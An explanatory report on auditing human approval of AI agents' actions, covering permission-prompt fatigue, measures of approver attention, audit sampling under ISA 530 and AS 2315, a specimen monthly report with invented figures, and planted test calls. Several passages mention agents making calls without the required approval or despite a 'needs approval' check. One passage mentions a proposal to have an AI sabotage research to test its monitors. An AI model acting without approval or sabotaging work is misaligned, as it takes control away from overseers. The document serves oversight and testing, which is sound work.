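Anthropic opposes rules that would require a person to approve every action, arguing that they add friction without necessarily adding safety. Its usage data partly support this argument. Developers can face dozens or hundreds of security decisions a day from permission prompts while doing other work, and people who tire of the prompts switch them off. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in the mode that bypasses permission prompts. A mandate could therefore produce a complete set of approval records while stopping very few actions.

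The case for human approval is strongest where nobody can undo the harm. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that tests before release can't cover every sequence of actions an agent might take, and that reviewing its output doesn't reliably catch errors. Somebody therefore has to judge the actions while the agent works. A finance manager approving a payment may also know things that no classifier can detect, such as that the firm is disputing the invoice. Her approval also makes a named person answerable for the payment.

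The two sides disagree less than this suggests. Mitchell and colleagues warn that constant supervision wears down the attention it depends on, and would reserve sign-off for decisions that need human judgement. Wu and colleagues suggest letting low-risk actions proceed, requiring approval for risky ones and forbidding some altogether. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Article 14 of the EU AI Act doesn't settle which actions need human approval.

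The evidence is mixed on whether people decide better when they see fewer prompts. Anthropic's testers missed most of the dangerous commands even early in a session. In another of Yan's groups, participants set standing rules first and then saw 10.9 prompts on average instead of 18. They approved 67% of the out-of-task actions that reached them, compared with 40% in the group that saw every action. That comparison is rough, because the participants' own rules determined which actions they saw and Yan added some participants to the group without random assignment.

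Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval. This suggests that people pay attention when they can see what they are deciding, although they may reject a plan only because they prefer a different approach.

Using both a classifier and a person seems sensible for actions that nobody can undo. If the wholesaler has five such payments a week, asking a manager about each one takes little time. But the testers added only six catches in 1,053, so the firm should find out whether its managers add more.

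### Measures of attention

A refusal rate near zero can mean that the requests are safe or that nobody is reading them. If 1% of requests deserve refusal, then in a month with 200 requests, a perfect approver refuses two and a careless one refuses none. That difference is too small to judge anyone by.

**Time to decide** is the easiest measure to collect. Mitchell and colleagues suggest checking whether review time falls while approvals stay constant, or fails to rise as the agent's work gets more complex. Two seconds may be enough for a familiar request, and a long time doesn't prove that anybody was reading, as with the waiting times in Claude Code's traces. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code changes proposed by agents. The median time from proposal to review rose from 3.9 hours in the earlier half of their reviews to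 13.5 in the later half. Yet they wrote fewer comments as they gained experience, so the extra hours were probably time in a queue. A firm should start timing when the approver opens the request, not when the agent sends it.

The refusal rate can fall because approvers tire or because agents improve. Yu and colleagues' reviewers approved 30.1% of agents' changes in the earlier half of the period and 36.8% in the later half. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over that time, so the reviewers hadn't become more lenient about everything. But the researchers had no direct measure of the quality of the agents' code and couldn't rule out that it had improved.

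**Opening the details**, such as the invoice behind a payment, gives an approver a chance to check them but doesn't show that they read them. An approver may not need to open anything if the prompt already contains the amount and payee. The details can also be useless, as when a command only names a script. Of the 290 problem reports in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), 31 involved prompts that didn't tell the user what the action would do. Asking for more information when the stakes rise is a more useful sign of attention.

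**Planted test requests** are the most direct way to measure whether approvers catch errors. The wholesaler could send its manager 20 false payment requests over several months and block payment even if she approves them. If she refuses 18, her catch rate is 90%, with a 95% interval of 69.9% to 97.2%. Her 1% refusal rate on real requests would then suggest that most of them are safe. That same 1% would be almost no evidence of their safety if she refused only three of the false ones.

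The tests show only whether she catches the kind of error the firm planted, and obvious fakes would make her score too high. The firm should send some tests during busy periods, when she is most likely to miss them. It also has to exclude the tests from its approval rate.

All four measures involve watching people at work. Mitchell and colleagues warn that employers could reuse the data in performance reviews, and that a measure loses its value once people start working towards it. An approver who knows the firm is monitoring her can wait ten seconds before clicking, open every attachment and occasionally refuse a harmless request, without reviewing requests more carefully.

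## Audit practice and a worked report: from sample results to a statement about compliance

Financial auditors often judge from a few dozen records whether a company followed a rule all year, such as a rule that a manager must approve every payment. They call the rule a control and the check a test of controls. An organisation can use the same procedure on its agents' records, although auditors' usual error limits are too loose for some agent actions.

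### How auditors test a control

The FRC's *ISA (UK) 530* (2025), from the UK's Financial Reporting Council, is the British edition of the international standard on audit sampling. The PCAOB's *AS 2315* comes from the board that oversees the auditors of US listed companies. The procedure is much the same in both:

1. Define the control and the deviation, which is a case where the control did not work as prescribed.
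2. Identify the population, the full set of items that the conclusion will cover, and check that it is complete.
3. Set a tolerable rate, the highest deviation rate the auditor would accept, and the acceptable risk of missing a higher one.
4. Choose the sample size and draw the items, ideally from the whole period.
5. Examine every item, and use the sample's deviation rate as the estimate for the population.
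6. Investigate the nature and cause of each deviation.

The definition of a deviation should include every condition that matters to the test and no others. If the control requires approval before a sensitive call runs, an approval that comes one minute late is a deviation, but a typing error in the payment reference is not, even if it causes trouble elsewhere.

The sample size depends mainly on the tolerable rate and the number of deviations the auditor expects. With the sizes below, a control whose true deviation rate equals the tolerable rate has at most a 5% chance of passing.

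| Tolerable rate | Calls needed if the sample may contain no deviations | Calls needed if it may contain one |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 46 |
| 5% | 59 | 93 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |

The PCAOB's example has a tolerable deviation rate of 5% and a sample of 60. The control can pass if the auditor finds no deviations, but with two or more, the auditor may conclude that the risk of the true rate exceeding 5% is too high. The example doesn't cover a single deviation, but a control that fails 5% of the time would produce at most one deviation in a sample of 60 about 19% of the time, well above the 5% to 10% risk that the PCAOB mentions as typical.

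The PCAOB suggests a tolerable rate of 5% or less when the sample is the main evidence, and 10% or more when other tests support it. At the invented company, with 20,000 sensitive calls a month, 5% would be 1,000 calls. Financial auditors can accept such rates because they want to know whether the accounts are right, and a payment with no evidence of approval may still be properly authorised and recorded. That reasoning doesn't apply when an agent has deleted a customer's only copy of a file, so the tolerable rate for such calls should be far lower.

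### Lost records and repeated causes

Under both standards, auditors are to count an item as a deviation if they can't examine it, for instance because the documents were lost, although the PCAOB qualifies this with "ordinarily". Zhao would instead leave such an item undetermined.

The two rules serve different purposes. An auditor deciding whether to rely on a control should count lost records as failures, since otherwise a company could improve its result by losing records. But if the company is deciding whether a manager broke the rules, a lost record isn't evidence against her. The company can serve both purposes by reporting a range, with the auditor's figure at the pessimistic end.

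When several deviations have a common feature, such as the same location or period, the FRC suggests that auditors may examine every item with that feature. Auditors can treat a deviation as a one-off only in "extremely rare circumstances", after extra work gives them a high degree of certainty that it doesn't represent the rest of the population. The fact that one agent produced the exceptions is therefore not a reason to leave them out of the rate.

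### What service auditors disclose

Software customers often ask their vendors for a SOC 2 report, in which an independent auditor examines controls over matters such as security and privacy. Linford & Co, an audit firm, says that the choice of sampling method can depend on how the population was generated. A population of agent records usually comes from a database query, so the auditor should read the query as well as its results. According to Tysiac in the *Journal of Accountancy*, the AICPA, the American accountants' institute, has published answers to common questions about SOC 2, including questions about sampling and whether the auditor's opinion addresses compliance with the law. A buyer shouldn't assume that the opinion covers legal compliance.

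The Malaysian Institute of Accountants' *ISAE 3402* (2022), a related international standard, covers service companies' controls over financial reporting, so it is closer to SOC 1 than to SOC 2. It distinguishes a type 1 report, on the design of controls at one date, from a type 2 report, which also covers whether they worked throughout a period. A screenshot of an agent's approval settings could support only a type 1 conclusion. In a type 2 report, the auditor has to disclose the sample size and the number and nature of any deviations, even if the control passed.

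The requirement to give the sample size applies only when there are deviations. The PCAOB's *AU Section 9324*, a 1995 interpretation that is no longer current, took the same approach and suggested the wording "No relevant exceptions noted" for a clean result. But the true exception rate could be as high as 11% after 25 clean calls, compared with 1% after 300, so a company reporting on its agents should always give the sample size.

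### Where agents differ from payment clerks

Software can check all 20,000 calls for an approval identifier, which an auditor with paper vouchers could not do. People then need a sample only for questions of judgement.

Frequent change is harder to deal with. A clerk's approval routine may stay the same for a year, but an agent can get a new model, tool or default setting in any week. ISAE 3402 forbids auditors from using a control's success in an earlier period as a reason to test less, and that rule seems even more appropriate for agents. A sample from the first week of November is weak evidence about the days after an update on the 19th.

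Violations can also cluster within runs. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) calculates that with ten items per cluster and a correlation of only 0.1, the design effect is 1.9. Sixty calls from six runs would then be about as informative as 32 independent calls. If 5% of all calls were deviations, the chance of a clean sample would rise from about 5% to roughly 20%, so auditors using the PCAOB's rule for 60 items would pass a bad control far too often.

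Agents' failures cluster to varying degrees. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) measured correlations of 0.08 to 0.16 between coding sessions in the same repository. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) found almost no dependence between successive missions, with a design effect of at most 1.15. Neither figure applies to calls within one run, where a single permission setting can determine every result. Drawing individual calls at random from the full list, as the company did for its sample of 600, avoids this problem.

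### One sample under four policies

The earlier calculations treated that sample as 540 approved calls and 60 unapproved ones. Suppose the reviewers read the records more closely, identify who or what gave each approval, and find that 24 of the 60 are undetermined. They also look for a control check on each call.

| Approval on record | Calls | Check on record | No check ran | Check undetermined |
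|---|---|---|---|---|
| A person, for this call | 300 | 291 | 3 | 6 |
| Standing permission | 120 | 117 | 1 | 2 |
| Configured rule | 90 | 90 | 0 | 0 |
| Approval software | 30 | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| None | 36 | 12 | 22 | 2 |
| Undetermined | 24 | 6 | 0 | 18 |
| All | 600 | 546 | 26 | 28 |

"90% approved" is true only if the policy accepts all four kinds of approval. The lower end of each range below assumes that none of the 24 undetermined calls had the required approval, and the upper end assumes that all did.

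| The policy accepts | Approved in the sample | Approval rate | With sampling error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only a person's decision on each call | 300 | 50% to 54% | 46% to 58% |
| Also standing permissions | 420 | 70% to 74% | 66% to 77% |
| Also configured rules | 510 | 85% to 89% | 82% to 91% |
| Also approval software | 540 | 90% to 94% | 87% to 96% |

The range in the last column runs from the lower end of the Wilson interval for the lower rate to the upper end of the interval for the higher rate. For a person's decision, these are the intervals for 300 and 324 approvals out of 600. A larger sample would narrow the range toward 50–54%, but no further, because the remaining gap comes from missing records.

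Between 36 and 60 of the calls (6% to 10%) had no approval of any kind. With sampling error, the range is about 4% to 13%. At a tolerable rate of 5%, the control would fail even if every undetermined call had an approval.

The check column separates two failures that need different fixes. For 22 of the 36 unapproved calls, no check ran. For another 12, the check ran but the call went ahead anyway. If the policy requires both a check and an approval, the PCAOB's approach treats them as one procedure and counts a failure of either as a deviation. 528 calls have both on record, so the combined rate is 88% to 93%, lower than the rate for either alone.

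### A specimen monthly report

The following report uses the most permissive of the four policies, and all its figures are invented.

| Line | Entry |
|---|---|
| Question | How often did sensitive calls have the approval that our policy requires? |
| Period | 1 to 30 November 2026 |
| Policy | Version 5, in force all month. It lists the sensitive tools and conditions. |
| Definition of approval | A decision by a person, a standing permission, a configured rule or approval software. It must come before the call, cover its arguments and still be valid. |
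| Population | 20,000 sensitive calls that went ahead, out of 2,000,000 calls on record |
| Exclusions | 310 refused calls, 140 calls in tagged test runs, and all agents on developers' laptops, which send us no records |
| Coverage | Payments: 288 of 300 bank transfers appear in the agents' log (96%; 95% interval 93.1% to 97.7%). Other calls: no independent record. |
| Check of the sensitive list | No sensitive calls among 300 drawn from the other 1,980,000. Up to 1% of those, or 19,800 calls, could still be sensitive. |
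| Sampling method | Simple random sample of 600 calls, each with a 3% chance of selection; seed on file |
| Approvals | 540 approved, 36 not approved, 24 undetermined. Rate: 90% to 94%, or 87% to 96% with sampling error. |
| Approvals by a person | 300 calls. Rate: 50% to 54%, or 46% to 58% with sampling error. |
| Control checks | 546 on record, 26 calls without a check, 28 undetermined. Rate: 91% to 96%, or 88% to 97% with sampling error. |
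| Undetermined approvals | 18 calls during an outage of the approval system on 11 November; 6 approvals that don't record the amount |
| Exceptions | 20 calls by one overnight agent after its update on 19 November; 12 calls that ran although the rule returned "needs approval"; 4 with no common cause. The annex lists all 36. |
| Follow-up | We have paused the overnight agent and are reading all 684 sensitive calls it has made since the update. The platform team will repair the rule by 11 December. |
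| Changes during the month | The update on 19 November. No changes to the policy or the log's fields. |

Some of these lines, especially the check of the sensitive list, make the company look worse than a single percentage would. Readers need that check most, because the other figures depend on the list. After repairing the overnight agent, the company should still count the agent's 20 calls as exceptions, because they happened in November.

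The coverage line may soon also matter more in professional audits. In August, the IAASB (2026), which sets the international standards, proposed revisions to its rules on audit evidence. *IAASB Proposed International Standards on Audit Evidence & Risk Response* (2026), a summary by the AUASB, the Australian standards board, lists accuracy, completeness, authenticity, absence of bias and credibility as attributes of reliable information. Auditors would have to obtain evidence of reliability, for example by testing the controls over the information. It would be hard to show that an agent's log is complete if nobody had compared it with another record. The proposals are still drafts and would apply only to audit periods beginning about 18 months or more after approval.

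### Wording the result

A customer may read only one sentence from this report, so that sentence must not claim more than the sample supports.

| The data support | The data do not support | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "In a random sample of 600 recorded sensitive calls from November, 540 had an approval that our policy accepts." | "All sensitive actions were approved." | The sample contains 36 exceptions. |
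| "A person approved about 46% to 58% of recorded sensitive calls individually." | "People approve 90% of sensitive actions." | Rules, software and standing permissions account for 240 of the 540 approvals. |
| "We found 36 calls without approval and could not determine the result for 24." | "10% of sensitive calls were unauthorised." | Some of the 24 may have had an approval. |
| "A control check is on record for 546 of the 600 calls." | "Our controls prevented unapproved actions." | Twelve calls ran after a check had asked for approval. |
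| "288 of 300 sampled bank transfers were in the agents' log." | "We log everything our agents do." | Twelve transfers were missing, and other actions have no independent record. |

"Our agents require human approval for sensitive actions" sounds like a description of the product, so a reader will take it to cover every call, including next month's. Reports under ISAE 3402 have to warn readers about the risk of projecting results into the future. A company whose agents change every few weeks should do the same, or at least state the month the sample covers.

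If the company had found no exceptions in 300 calls, it could write, "We found no exceptions in a random sample of 300 recorded calls. With 95% confidence, the true rate was below about 1%." It couldn't write "every call was approved". Zhao recommends that operators put a public claim into checkable form before publishing it, and keep the completed worksheet with the claim. The worksheet has a line for what can't be checked, such as what the approver understood.

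### Comparing one month with the next

Small differences may be noise, and even large ones may come from the measurement.

If an update in mid-December renames the field that identifies human approvals, the old query will make the rate appear to drop from 50% to 25%. A sudden change on a release date is a good reason to check the query first.

A new tool can change the overall approval rate by changing the mix of calls. If the company adds a browser tool that makes 5,000 sensitive calls a month, and people approve only 10% of them, the overall rate falls from 50% to 42% (10,500 of 25,000), while the rate for the older tools stays at 50%. Publishing both rates shows that supervision of the older tools hasn't weakened, but that the new tool runs with little supervision.

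When a default changes, as with the switch to auto mode, the report needs separate figures for before and after. When the policy changes, reviewers can classify one month's sample under both versions to see how much of the change in the figures comes from the new definition. This takes little extra time because they have already read the calls.

Targets create a further problem, because teams can meet them without supervising anything more closely. Suppose people approved 10,000 of 20,000 sensitive calls, and the company sets a target to raise that rate. A team then decides that its file-sharing tool is no longer sensitive, which removes 6,000 calls from the count, 500 of them approved. The approval rate rises from 50% to 68% (9,500 of 14,000), but the number of sensitive files leaving the company stays the same.

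If the target counts every kind of approval, a team can raise its rate by widening its standing permissions instead of reviewing more calls. About 1,200 calls a month have no approval of any kind, and one broad permission covering all of them would raise the rate from 90% to 96%.

Publishing the counts behind the rate helps, because readers can then easily see a drop from 20,000 sensitive calls to 14,000. The report can also list the tools removed from the sensitive list and the standing permissions that became broader. Someone outside the team should approve both kinds of change. It would probably be even better not to tie bonuses to the rate at all, and to set targets for fixing the causes of exceptions.

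### When to examine or block every call

The PCAOB accepts sampling because examining everything usually costs too much compared with the harm from a wrong conclusion. When the cost is justified, the PCAOB says the only alternative is to examine all the data. Auditors also examine some items individually, such as very large ones, because they aren't willing to accept any sampling risk for them.

For agents, the equivalent items are calls where a single failure would be unacceptable. If nobody can reverse a call's effect, examining it afterwards isn't enough, so the system must block the call until someone approves it.

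| Calls | Before the call runs | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Routine calls that aren't sensitive, such as calendar searches | No approval | Keep at least a sample, and look for sensitive calls in it |
| Sensitive calls that people can undo, such as edits to shared files | A rule or standing permission | Keep every record and examine a sample |
| Calls that nobody can undo or that could cause serious harm, such as large payments, permanent deletions and new administrator rights | Block until a person approves | Compare every call with its approval and with an independent record |

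The block should sit outside the agent's harness where possible. In Zhao's worked case, one recommended repair is to have the mail gateway check for a valid approval before delivering an email. The gateway would then stop an unapproved email instead of leaving it for a reviewer to find weeks later. The block must also hold the call when the approval system is down, or an outage would let unapproved calls through.

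Approving a limited batch of calls, as Zhao recommends and policy P-7 allows, also meets the last row and requires fewer prompts than approving each call separately. Even if the block works perfectly, a sample is still useful because software can't easily check whether the approver had good reasons.

### Planted calls and targeted trials

A month's records may contain no attempt to do what a control is supposed to stop. If no agent tried to make an unapproved payment of €1 million in November, the sample can't show whether the control would have blocked one. The company has to test the control by attempting such a payment with a test account.

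Repeating one test 20 times adds little, because software usually treats identical calls the same way. The tests should vary the amount, the tool and the route, including a payment made through the shell instead of the payment tool. For each call, they should check whether the block stopped it, whether the log recorded it and whether the reviewers' query found it. The report should list these planted calls on a separate line.

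Reviewers need testing too. Zhao proposes planting known violations in a set of complete records, deleting fields or whole entries, and then scoring reviewers on correct verdicts, false accusations and time taken. Nobody has yet reported running this trial, but a company could start by adding 20 altered records to the monthly sample. To test automated monitors, Bodkin and colleagues describe a proposal by Chan and others to direct an AI system to sabotage research and see whether the oversight in daily use catches the sabotage.

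Other trials test what the agents themselves do. *Diagnosing Tool-Selection Reasoning in LLM Agents with Canary Tools* (2026) gave agents tempting but unsuitable tools and recorded which ones they picked. A firm could likewise plant a tool that its policy forbids. *Auditing Agent Harness Safety* (2026) runs agents against mock services, so no real customer data is at risk. The agents can't see the policy rules or manipulate the channels used to collect evidence.

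Trials are most useful where the log has few records. In *Adaptive Probe Design for Auditing AI Agents*, Li, Bi and Ding (2026) combine existing logs with a limited number of trials in situations that the agent will often meet but the logs rarely contain. If the old system never entered such a situation, collecting more of its logs won't provide examples of it. The method improved their estimates in two simulated environments and on real driving data, but they didn't test it on agents that call tools. Following the same principle, the company would run trials of foreign-currency payments before letting the agent make them, since November's domestic payments can't show how the approval step will handle foreign ones.

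The trials also have to be realistic. *PROBE* (2026), a method for training an AI auditor to find policy violations, requires plausible conversations because a violation in an unrealistic one doesn't show that real users could cause it. It counts the distinct policies that an agent violated in each episode, so an auditor can't improve its score by triggering the same easy violation repeatedly. A company should likewise report "the agent broke three of our twelve rules in the trials" and describe each violation. It should not use the number of successful attacks to estimate a violation rate for ordinary work.
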